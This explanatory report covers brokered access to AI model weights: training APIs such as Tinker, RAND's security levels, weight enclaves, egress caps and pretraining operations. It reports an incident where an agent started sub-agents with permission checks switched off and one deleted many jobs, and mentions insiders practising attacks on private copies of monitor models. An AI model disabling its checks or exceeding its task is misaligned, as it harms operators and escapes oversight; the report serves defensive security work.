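# Frontier lab research that resists brokered access to model weights

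## What brokered access is and why labs want it

Brokered access lets an AI developer's researchers work on a model without giving them its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer keeps the weights inside a service called the broker. A researcher sends the broker a request, such as a batch of text and an instruction to train on it, and the broker runs the operation and sends back the result. Labs want this for security. A researcher who never holds the weights cannot simply copy them, and neither can an AI agent working under the researcher's account or an intruder who has taken over that account.

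Customers of AI companies already use models this way, typing text in and getting text back. Researchers inside a lab also train models, study how training changes them, analyze the weights to find out what they do, average two versions into a third, and rewrite the low-level code that runs on the chips. A broker suits only some of this work. The more work it suits badly, the more people must keep raw access, meaning the ability to read the weights directly and so to copy them.

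### What there is to protect

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and puts those lists through dozens of layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers in that calculation. The architecture specifies how many tables of weights there are, their shapes, and the order in which the computation uses them. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model on suitable hardware with no record of what they do, and the developer cannot recall a copy.

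Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its output, and unlike the weights, they change with every input. A model with 100 layers that passes 16,384 numbers per token from each layer to the next, at two bytes a number, produces about 3.3 megabytes of activations per token. For a million tokens, or several novels' worth of text, that is 3.3 terabytes (TB).

Training sets the weights. At each step a program runs the model on a batch of examples and scores its predictions with one number, the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. The program then computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. A full gradient has one entry per weight, so it is as long as the model. An optimizer, the algorithm that does the adjusting, uses the gradient to nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, long the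 standard choice, keeps two running averages for each weight $w$. If $g_t$ is that weight's gradient at step $t$, then

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ averages recent gradients to smooth out their direction, and $v$ tracks their typical size, so that a weight with large, erratic gradients changes in smaller steps. These two averages are the optimizer state. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both a little below one, set how quickly older gradients lose influence; $\eta$ is the step size, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Adam also rescales both averages during the first steps, when they include few gradients.

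A checkpoint is a saved state of the model at one point in training. Running the model requires only the weights, usually stored at 16 bits each. To resume training where it stopped, a lab also needs the optimizer state and, in the common setup, a second copy of the weights at 32 bits. Labs keep this copy, called the "master weights", because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. The sizes for a model with one trillion parameters are listed below, with the time needed to send each part out over a connection limited to one megabyte per second (an illustrative rate).

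| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time to send out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | 23 days |
| Master weights, 32 bits | 4 | 4 TB | 46 days |
| Adam's two averages, 32 bits | 8 | 8 TB | 93 days |
| Complete training checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB | 162 days |

A thief who just wants to use the model needs only what is in the first row. The other rows matter to someone who wants to continue the training run and to researchers who study how training works.

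Labs train models in two broad stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. It changes every weight and can occupy thousands of chips for months. Post-training starts from the pretrained checkpoint and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the optimizer reinforces whatever earned a high score. It can adjust all the weights, or freeze them and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Most fine-tuning experiments combine the same few operations in different ways, so a brokering service can offer them, but redesigning the model or the optimizer changes the operations themselves.

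### Loading the weights or sending a request

Ordinarily, a researcher writes a script and submits it to a cluster whose machines have permission to read the stored model. The script loads the checkpoint into memory and can then multiply, average or print the weights, or save them under a new name, as it could with any other arrays. Buck Shlegeris, who heads an AI safety nonprofit, described the consequence in October 2025 in Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*. Because the script may do arbitrary computation on the weights, its author can write a copy to the machine's own storage, move it elsewhere and perhaps steal it. The size of the weights is only a modest obstacle because machine learning research produces very large files anyway, and a thief could split the weights into fragments and take them out one at a time.

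A lab cannot easily stop a script from copying a model without also stopping the research, because copying requires only permission to read the weights and write large files. The research itself requires reading the weights, and it usually requires writing large files too, because training jobs save checkpoints all the time.

Labs worry about more than theft, because a researcher who can load the weights can also run the model with no log of its answers, or fine-tune it privately and use the result. Labs also use models to monitor for dangerous actions, and Shlegeris adds that an insider with a private copy of the monitor could practise on it until they found a trick that got past it. Loading a model also reveals its architecture. Shlegeris is less sure how much this matters, because he thinks architectural changes account for a minority of algorithmic progress since the transformer, the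 design behind current language models.

A broker holds the model's weights, and the researcher's code runs elsewhere. To fine-tune the model, the code sends the broker examples and a rule for computing the loss. The broker calculates the gradient, updates the weights and returns the loss. Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, works roughly like this for outside customers. The year before Tinker launched, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on securing weights recommended hardened interfaces. With a broker in place, an insider who wants the weights has to break into its servers, which Shlegeris considers far easier to defend against than the misuse of weights by people who already hold them. An insider might still use permitted training requests to make the model behave badly, and Shlegeris does not know whether anyone can reliably prevent or detect that.

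A 2026 breach illustrates the difference between stealing the use of a model and stealing its weights. In April, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. A security blogger recounts the episode in a reading of the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never accessed the weights. If they had copied the weights, revoking the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

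The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which now do part of the research. An agent that submits jobs with its user's permissions can do what the user can do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an employee giving an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the sub-agents, and staff found out from the damage. The company believes, but cannot confirm, that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. Nothing suggests that it tried to copy a model. But a broker would give an agent less freedom on such a cluster, because every operation on the weights would pass through one service that can log it.

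### How labs guard their weights now

Anthropic has published the most detail. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 standard, the stricter of the two levels of protection it had defined for its models up to then. It reported more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve access to weights, and a first version of egress bandwidth limits. These limits cap the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit would force an attacker to sustain traffic for weeks, as the last column of the table above suggests, giving the security team time to notice. An attacker can shorten the transfer by rounding the weights to 4 bits, which cuts 2 TB to 0.5 TB at some loss of quality.

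As of February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed ten notable controls. Several of them make it harder to take a model outside the security perimeter but do much less to keep researchers who already have permission from holding one in the first place. Two-party approval governs who gets access, but not what an approved script does afterwards. The allowlist of approved software applies to employees' devices, while research code runs on the cluster. Storage restrictions stop anyone from writing weights to locations outside the perimeter, but they allow a second copy inside it. Egress limits also apply only at the perimeter.

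Anthropic is open about this gap. Earlier in May 2025 it had amended its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 must withstand, and the exclusion remains. The term is misleading because it depends on access, not skill. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request access for a limited time. ASL-3 is therefore not required to stop researchers who load weights to do their work, even those with no talent for hacking. Critics and company staff have since disagreed over whether the definition includes employees of the cloud providers that host the models. Brokering could move many researchers out of the excluded group, provided "access" means a way to reach the weights themselves. Read literally, the definition would also cover anyone who sends requests to a broker, since a broker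 is a system that processes weights.

The August report, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises it, lists ten controls and again excludes sophisticated insiders, along with state attackers who have novel chains of unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic says no frontier developer meets the higher bar of protecting against these attackers. It also expects stealing weights to become more tempting as it closes legitimate routes to a model's abilities. Anthropic withholds caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and does not identify the six, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work in practice.

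Anthropic's plans go further than its present controls. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, the company aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise weights and training. By January 2027 it wants central records of all critical AI development, with AI systems searching them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It is also working on isolated networks, which in May 2026 it doubted were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and it now plans to deploy inference systems (the ones that run finished models) in isolated environments soon. Unlike a broker, an isolated network may still let a researcher's code read the weights, but it stops the code from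 sending them outside.

OpenAI's published controls follow a similar pattern. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says that access to research storage containing weights requires approval from several people and expires unless renewed. The research environment blocks outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. OpenAI also wrote that research sometimes makes exceptions essential and that other controls compensate for them. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, also from OpenAI, explains why the company has to let weights near researchers at all. Researchers must train new models to develop them, and training requires the weights to be on research infrastructure.

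OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, comes closer to brokering. Under the framework, only authorized staff get "interface access" to the parameters of unreleased models, and OpenAI limits the rate of that access and monitors it. OpenAI does not say which operations the interface permits or how much of its research goes through it, and whether brokering works depends on both.

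In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its research environments again, after an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical cyberattack abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists fewer standing privileges and stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code. The main aim was to contain models, not to stop staff from copying them. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of workloads were still on hold. Retrofitting security onto a working research cluster is expensive, and moving researchers to a broker would be a similar retrofit.

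Google DeepMind's rules are more general. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties security measures to a model's abilities and directs them against both theft and unauthorized modification of weights. The April revision has a new security level for misuse risks that adds protection against insiders, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company is aware that many people end up with access to the weights, because collecting data, pretraining and post-training take many teams.

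### The claim that most research could do without

It is hard to tell from outside how many people work this way. Shlegeris made what he called an informed guess that a large fraction of frontier lab researchers do work that involves fine-tuning, and that 90% of them do it with scripts on machines that have access to the weights. He works closely with the field, and Thinking Machines gave his organisation early access to Tinker in return for bug reports. He had no survey or access logs, so the 90% figure indicates that the practice is common but is too uncertain to use in calculations.

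His more consequential claim is that most research at these companies, perhaps the vast majority, could continue without direct access to dangerous weights. His working definition of "dangerous" was any model more capable than those available in October 2025. Anthropic has since found a large jump in offensive cyber ability when it tested Mythos 5, so by this definition labs now handle dangerous weights every day.

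A large group of projects could run through an interface like Tinker's: most research on RL algorithms, the search for new sources of RL tasks, and studies of how training shapes a model's personality. The interface currently trains only adapters. Shlegeris thinks it could easily support training all the weights, though a lab would then lose the savings from serving many users' adapters on one shared model. Researchers have accepted such a service before, and by his account were delighted to stop hosting models themselves and send their queries to a central inference server. That was easier to accept, because a researcher who only wants a model's answers loses nothing by not holding the weights.

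For other work he concedes that the interface is too coarse, and argues that a harmless stand-in will do:

- Performance engineering, which makes models run faster on the hardware, can usually use early checkpoints of a large model, from before it has become very capable.
- Pretraining research mostly consists of experiments on small models. If RL turns out to supply much of a model's ability, even full-size pretrained models may not be very dangerous.
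- Research on new optimizers can also use small models or early checkpoints.
- Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, gets only a "maybe", because the research may have to use the final model that the lab intends to deploy.

The main remaining exception is interpretability, the study of model internals, which works on the weights and activations of the model in question. Shlegeris argues that even if 10% of researchers still needed direct access, the lab would gain a great deal, because it could concentrate its scrutiny on them. The 10% is a hypothetical figure, not an estimate.

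Shlegeris's sorting is more optimistic than it first appears, because only the first group of projects would move behind a broker. Performance engineers, pretraining researchers and optimizer designers would still load weights, but from weaker models. For them, the security gain depends on whether experiments on a small model or an early checkpoint give the same results as experiments on the protected model would. Shlegeris asserts that they do in a sentence or two for each kind of work, without testing it.

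## How brokers work and what they refuse

Research can move behind a broker only if the broker supports the operations the research needs. The published designs differ in what a researcher may send, which code runs next to the weights, and how much data may come back. All of them refuse some operations that a script on an ordinary cluster can perform.

### RAND's three interfaces

The RAND (2024) report that recommended hardened interfaces also sketches how to build them. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states. Interface rules begin at SL3, the level for resisting criminal groups and a company's own employees. At SL3, even authorized staff may no longer load the weights on an ordinary connected machine. Every route to any copy of the weights must follow at least one of three designs.

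One design offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and judged difficult to use for copying the model. For everyday use, a function takes text and returns tokens, possibly with the raw scores used to choose each one. For fine-tuning, RAND proposes two functions. The forward function takes the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens and returns the output of the model's final layer. The researcher's own code uses that output to compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the output. The backward function takes this gradient, carries it back through the network and returns the gradient for the inputs. The researcher can therefore use any loss that depends on the final layer without receiving the weights. RAND doesn't describe how the service then updates the weights, which a real training service has to do.

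The reviewers have to consider what a function reveals over many calls as well as in one. RAND rules out even a function that looks up one weight at a time, because repeated calls could reveal the full set. It also warns against running the model with whatever loss function a user supplies and returning the result. Such a broker therefore refuses a researcher who wants to inspect a single parameter, which is a normal part of debugging.

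RAND's other two designs permit arbitrary code and restrict its results. In the output-limited design, a researcher uploads code and data to a secure server through an input-only connection. The code can use the weights in any way, but its results leave through a separate connection that limits their total size, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. This suits researchers who need to improvise but can work with small outputs. RAND expects that labs may have to develop ways to compress results efficiently and to keep researchers from accidentally using up their allowance.

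In the isolated design, researchers work on computers with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. They can run any code there and look at as much output as they want, but they can take out only what they remember or write on paper. RAND considers this design promising for the most flexible work, but it costs more and is harder to scale. RAND also thinks it may become harder to ensure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

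RAND also limits how many people may use each route. It allows 100 people to run output-limited code, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies of the weights. Every copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive. RAND sets no numerical limit for reviewed functions. The public can use inference, and trusted researchers can use the fine-tuning pair. Under the limits for output-limited code and the isolated network, at most 150 people could run their own code on the weights. If 10% of researchers needed to, as in Shlegeris's hypothetical case, 150 people would be enough for a lab with 1,500 researchers.

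The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limiting the number of people with access to model weights. Some said that a lab could not secure its weights unless that number fell to the low tens. Others called a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict, since a researcher who works through a constrained interface poses less risk than one with raw access.

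RAND notes that many existing workflows fit none of the three designs, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, because it gives the user full access to the weights. A debugger can pause a program and display any array in memory. Interpretability libraries typically load the model into the researcher's own program, where they can read or change any number as it runs. The same software could in principle run in the isolated room, or on the output-limited server if it printed very little. RAND's objection therefore applies to how researchers now use these tools, on connected clusters with no cap on output. Services that attach a researcher's function to the activations of a remote model are another way to avoid the problem.

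### Tinker's calls

Tinker is the most flexible working example of the reviewed-function design. Redwood Research explains that earlier training services, such as OpenAI's, trained on a customer's data with the provider's own algorithm. Tinker breaks training into small steps that customers can assemble into their own algorithm. The customer's training loop can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor (GPU), according to Thinking Machines' overview page, *Tinker*.

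| Call | Researcher sends | Service does | Researcher receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forward` | Examples and the name of a loss | Runs the model | Log-probabilities and the loss |
| `forward_backward` | The same | Runs the model, computes gradients and adds them to a running total | Model outputs and the loss |
| `optim_step` | Step size and other settings | Updates the trainable weights | Confirmation |
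| `sample` | A prompt and a length limit | Generates text | The generated tokens |
| `save_state` | A name | Stores a checkpoint | The path to the checkpoint |

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. To fine-tune on examples, the researcher alternates `forward_backward` and `optim_step`. For reinforcement learning, the loop calls `sample` to collect answers, scores them on the researcher's machine, and sends them back with numbers that make the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. The checkpoint stays on the server throughout, and the researcher refers to it by its path.

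Researchers often want a loss that the provider did not think of. RAND's warning about arbitrary loss functions might seem to rule this out, but Tinker has a way to support many of them without running the researcher's function next to the weights. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* sets out the method. The service first runs the model and returns the log-probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ of the target tokens. The researcher's machine computes the custom loss $L = f(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n)$ and works out how fast it changes with each log-probability:

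$$c_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \ell_i}$$

It sends these numbers to the service, which treats them as constants and computes the gradient of a much simpler loss:

$$S(w) = \sum_i c_i\,\ell_i(w)$$

By the chain rule, $S$ and $L$ have the same gradient with respect to the weights $w$:

$$\nabla_w L = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial \ell_i}\,\nabla_w \ell_i(w) = \sum_i c_i\,\nabla_w \ell_i(w) = \nabla_w S$$

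The update is therefore exact, though the service receives only a weighted sum. Researchers can use this to train on pairs of answers, for example, with a loss that compares the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The extra forward pass increases computation by half, and Thinking Machines says a step can take up to three times as long because of how the service schedules requests.

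The derivation also shows that the method works only when the loss depends on the model through the log-probabilities of chosen tokens. A researcher who wants to penalize a pattern in the activations of layer 40, or keep certain weights close to their starting values, cannot compute the necessary $c_i$ because the service does not return activations or weights.

Returning so little helps security. A log-probability takes up 4 bytes, while one token's final-layer activations take up 33 KB in the 100-layer example model from earlier. RAND's sketch would return about 33 KB if it sent the activations themselves.

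An internal broker would still need to differ from Tinker in a few ways. Tinker serves models whose weights are already public, so customers can download what they have trained. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the technical reference for these calls, lists one that exports weights in a standard format. A lab would have to remove that call or require approval for each use. The reference also lists gradients among the outputs of `forward_backward`. A broker has good reason to keep gradients on the server, since `optim_step` uses the total held there and the gradient for a whole model has as many values as the model has weights. Tinker now supports some custom losses that run on the server. These avoid the slow second pass, but a lab's security team would have to review them like any other code with access to the weights.

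Some of Tinker's restrictions are specific to the product, not the general approach. Tinker trains only low-rank adapters, while Together AI's *API Reference* describes a service with the same basic calls that can also train all of a model's weights. Other restrictions are harder to lift. Customers can choose between Adam and one other optimizer and adjust the settings of either, but `optim_step` does not accept a custom update rule. The reference has no call for reading an activation, adding a layer or averaging two checkpoints. A provider could add a function for any of these, but someone would have to write and review it, and each addition gives an attacker another function to misuse.

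### Weight enclaves

Another approach is to let a much wider range of programs run beside the weights but inspect each one first. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, proposes this. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from frontier labs and wants the labs to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft is mainly intended for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research.

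The draft confines all work on protected models to a network with no outside connections. Training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability take place in weight enclaves, which are more tightly isolated segments of that network. The rest of the network is for work that does not touch the protected weights directly.

A researcher writes and tests a program outside the enclave. The organization evaluates the program and then signs it cryptographically, and the chips in the enclave check the signature before they run anything. The check covers the compiled code for individual operations as well as the main program, which matters a great deal to people whose job is writing that code. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding in the enclave, so a researcher cannot type a line, look at the result and decide what to type next. Exploratory work becomes a series of submissions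 that each take time.

Approving each operation separately is not enough, because a compromised machine might combine harmless operations into a program that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or the lab could merge many operations into larger units and verify each unit as a whole. They list as an open question whether such checks are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability. The draft permits this research inside the enclave, but nobody has yet shown that it can be done under the full set of protections.

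Results leave the enclave through hardware that physically limits the outgoing data rate. If every software defence fails, the cap still determines how long a theft would take. The cap is useful only if the model is much larger than the results researchers need. Otherwise, Thiergart and colleagues say, a lab needs other controls. They have not chosen a rate because they want each organization to set its own, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

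Several of their suggestions reduce the amount of data that has to cross the boundary:

- A lab can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses.
- A program can average or filter its results before sending them.
- The inference system can remove a model's written-out reasoning and return only its answer.
- A protected model can send out a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside then carries out.

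Removing the reasoning would be a poor choice for a safety researcher studying how the model reached its answer. That researcher would have to do that analysis inside the enclave.

The cap also affects work that never leaves the lab. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to another enclave, so anything above the cap has to travel between them on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

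An enclave uses both code review and a cap on output, while RAND's SL3 requires only one of them. In return, a signed program can work directly on any weight or activation, which Tinker's calls do not allow. Researchers can run an interpretability study in an enclave if they can write it down in full before it starts.

### Hardware for finished models

RAND's higher security levels enforce the restrictions in hardware and permit fewer operations. At SL4, outside connections pass through special-purpose devices that cannot run arbitrary code and that offer a simple interface for inference and, if necessary, for training or fine-tuning. At SL5, a lab can keep weights in a completely isolated network or in a sealed hardware module. The module would support fine-tuning and inference "but nothing more", with a restricted choice of loss functions. RAND expected labs to use the isolated network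 for training and for at least the research that requires direct access, including some interpretability work.

A more recent proposal, in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is narrower still. It describes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. Experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the module eighth in importance among the paper's priorities. Its interface would support inference "and potentially other functions", which the paper does not specify. The paper recommends developing a chip with write-once storage for the weights and no general-purpose instructions. A researcher could not fine-tune a model stored this way, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

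Even measuring the model's behaviour might become harder. To stop anyone from reconstructing a model from its answers, Gekker and colleagues consider withholding the model's reasoning, adding noise, and returning only the most likely tokens instead of all the probabilities. Those measures would matter little to most customers, but a researcher comparing two versions of a model might no longer be able to detect small differences between them. The complete module is probably several years from production. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) similarly describes facilities for protecting trained models. Hardware of this kind could secure the copies that serve customers, but the copies that researchers study and modify would need separate protection.

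### How much can leave

RAND gives several inconsistent example figures for the output budget, or cap on outgoing data, in its output-limited design. The examples below use a 1-terabyte (TB) model, which has 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each. RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models were already at least that large.

RAND's suggested ceiling of 1% a year would let 10 GB leave. Its example of a server that returns 400 KB an hour fits easily: over the 8,760 hours of a year, that comes to 3.5 GB. (RAND describes this rate as about 100 bits per second. It is really about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, so the text probably confuses the two units.)

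RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month, with at most 50 accounts. Together they could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60% of the model and sixty times the 1% ceiling. The total would stay within 1% only if the model were at least 60 TB. At the server's rate of 400 KB an hour, sending one researcher's monthly 1 GB would take 104 days. To keep all 50 accounts within 10 GB a year, the lab would have to limit each one to about 17 MB a month.

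The mismatch is larger still because a thief wouldn't need the full 1 TB. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits produces a usable copy of 250 GB. RAND therefore says that labs should calculate their limits from the 4-bit size, even if they never store the model that way. It also allows for mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Part of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might provide dangerous abilities by itself. A quarter of 250 GB is about 63 GB, one-sixteenth of the original size. RAND recommends assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory, and preferably less, because people will probably find more ways to reduce it.

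The table compares RAND's example limits with the model's full size and its 4-bit size. The last two rows show limits from the higher security levels.

| RAND's example limit | Data out per year | Share of 1 TB | Share of the 4-bit copy (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| SL3: 1% a year | 10 GB | 1% | 4% |
| SL3: 50 accounts at 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 240% |
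| SL4: 5% a year | 50 GB | 5% | 20% |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 240% |

Measured against the 4-bit size, even the 400 KB server exceeds 1% a year. RAND's tenfold discount lowers the ceiling to 1 GB a year for everyone, or 114 KB an hour.

The SL4 and SL5 limits are stricter than they look. SL3's cap covers only researchers who run arbitrary code, while SL4's 5% cap covers every continuous connection out of the protected environment. At SL5, several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network. RAND expects this to happen rarely, so the 50 GB monthly cap is a backstop rather than an allowance for researchers. But a lab that copied the 50 GB figure without checking it against the size of its model could end up with a cap that does little to slow a theft.

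A cap on every connection would also limit research that uses reviewed functions. Suppose a reinforcement learning run has 1,000 steps and generates 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens at each step. If the service returns 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its log-probability, the run sends out 8 GB. The 5% limit would allow the whole lab six such runs a year. Moving the researcher's loop inside the protected environment would avoid the cap, because traffic there does not count, but someone would then have to review the loop as code running near the weights.

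RAND's experts had a heated debate about such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and could be introduced without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Both could be right about different research, because the size of results varies so much between projects.

### Three questions for each kind of research

Some research doesn't need the protected model's actual weights, only a model with weights of the right shapes. For example, a program that multiplies two tables of weights takes about as long when the tables contain random numbers, so the lab can time it without using the protected model. But a researcher who wants to know why a particular model lies in a given situation has to study that model. The experiments that Shlegeris would move to small models or early checkpoints fall between these cases. Whether they need the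 protected weights depends on how well results from the substitutes carry over.

Brokered access depends on whether the researcher can specify the computation in advance. Tinker requires them to express it in the available calls, and a weight enclave requires them to finish the program before anyone signs it. Fine-tuning one model with twenty different step sizes is easy to specify, but tracking down an unexplained fault is not, because each observation determines what to look at next. Many projects begin with exploration and end with a fixed procedure, so the same researcher may need different kinds of access as a project progresses.

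The size of the result varies enormously, as the following examples show using RAND's figure of 400 KB an hour. The activations come from the same 100-layer model.

| Result | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| The loss at each of 100,000 training steps | 400 KB | 1 hour |
| All activations for one token | 3.3 MB | 8 hours |
| Log-probabilities for a million tokens | 4 MB | 10 hours |
| The change in every weight of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits | 2 TB | 570 years |
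| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | 935 years |

Researchers usually use another program to reduce 3.3 TB of activations to a chart or a few averages. If that program can run beside the weights, only the chart or averages have to leave. The size of a result therefore depends partly on whether the researcher knows beforehand which summary to ask for. A project that needs the real values, cannot be planned in advance and produces results too large to send out can only use RAND's isolated room, which has 50 places.

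## Pretraining runs and the study of training dynamics

A pretraining program has to hold the weights, because it reads and overwrites every parameter at every step. The program still needs this access when a lab runs it inside a broker or an enclave, but the lab can decide who writes the program, who starts and stops it, and who may open the files it saves.

### The job and the people who run it

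The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, published an unusually complete record of a pretraining run in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Their largest model has about 375 billion parameters and was pretrained for 450,000 steps. The software splits the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs and gathers one layer at a time as the computation reaches it. Code on one eight-GPU machine can therefore read every layer in turn, so an attacker would not need to control the whole cluster.

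The job saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or roughly 1,800 over the run. At 14 bytes per parameter, each would take up 5.3 TB, and all of them together 9.5 petabytes. The team deletes most of the older ones and usually keeps one every 5,000 steps. A scheduled program copies finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, and other programs evaluate them or convert them to other formats. All these programs need to read the checkpoints, so their automated accounts would still have raw access even if every employee lost it.

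The engineers who operate the run need much less. They use a tool with three commands: start a run, stop it, or relaunch it from the most recent valid checkpoint. A separate monitor reads the recent loss values every 30 minutes. If ten consecutive values exceed 0.97 and the largest exceeds 1.2, it returns the run to a checkpoint from before the loss rose. (The normal loss at that stage was about 0.9.) Neither tool exposes the weights, so a lab could put both behind a broker with little change.

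The people who write the training code are harder to restrict, because their code could save an extra copy of the weights whenever it saves a checkpoint. The lab has to either review that code before it runs, as in a weight enclave, or accept that these people have raw access to the weights.

### Spikes, rollbacks and repairs

Researchers follow a run mainly through summary numbers. The table gives sizes for the K2 model, assuming 4 bytes per number. The 16 statistics per layer are illustrative and might include the size of the weights, the size of the gradient and the largest activation.

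| What researchers look at | What the job reads to compute it | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model's predictions | 4 bytes a step |
| Gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient | All 1.5 TB of the gradient | 4 bytes a step |
| Update norm, the overall size of the change to the weights | The change to every weight | 4 bytes a step |
| 16 statistics for each of 61 layers | Weights, gradients and activations | 3.9 KB a step |
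| Adam's two running averages in full | The optimizer state | 3.0 TB a checkpoint |

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. Many spikes disappear within a few steps, but some ruin the run. To count them, the K2 Team compared each loss value $y_t$ with its recent history:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - \tilde{y}_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $\tilde{y}_t$ is the median loss over a window covering the latest 1% of the run, and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance from it. The constant makes $z_t$ comparable to a number of standard deviations. A spike starts when $z_t$ rises above 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps. In the first 210,000 steps, the team found 83 spikes on the path that led to the final model and 184 on abandoned branches. The calculation uses only the loss, which takes up 1.8 MB for all 450,000 steps of the final path.

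The usual response was to resume from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases the run went back further. One spike near step 199,540 raised the loss from about 0.9 to as high as 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run got past that point. More spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The monitor resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got the run through. An engineer could do all this through a broker, because the only decision is which checkpoint to resume from.

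The team could use the gradient norm to predict spikes only about ten steps ahead. The odds of a spike nearly doubled when the norm was one standard deviation higher than usual (on a log scale) over the preceding ten steps. Higher values 11 to 100 steps before a spike added no measurable information. Ten steps is too short for a person watching a chart to react, but a program inside the job can, for example by shrinking the next update.

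Marin, an open lab that publishes its experiments, had more trouble training a 32-billion-parameter model. Its *Marin 32B Retrospective* describes frequent loss spikes over the first 70,000 steps. At step 56,400, engineers lowered the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2, about the norm's typical value. At step 72,200, they added a filter that shrank unusually large updates to the weights, because Marin's working log showed that such updates always came before a loss spike. They also tried skipping those updates entirely. By step 80,000, spikes were still occurring despite all these measures.

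The engineers then rebuilt the optimizer state outside the run, including the history of update sizes that their filter needed. This helped for a few thousand steps. Next they kept the weights and replaced Adam with a newer optimizer, Muon, but the loss eventually began to climb. Finally they loaded the weights from step 80,000 into a slightly different architecture with QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that determine how much the model attends to each earlier token. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared.

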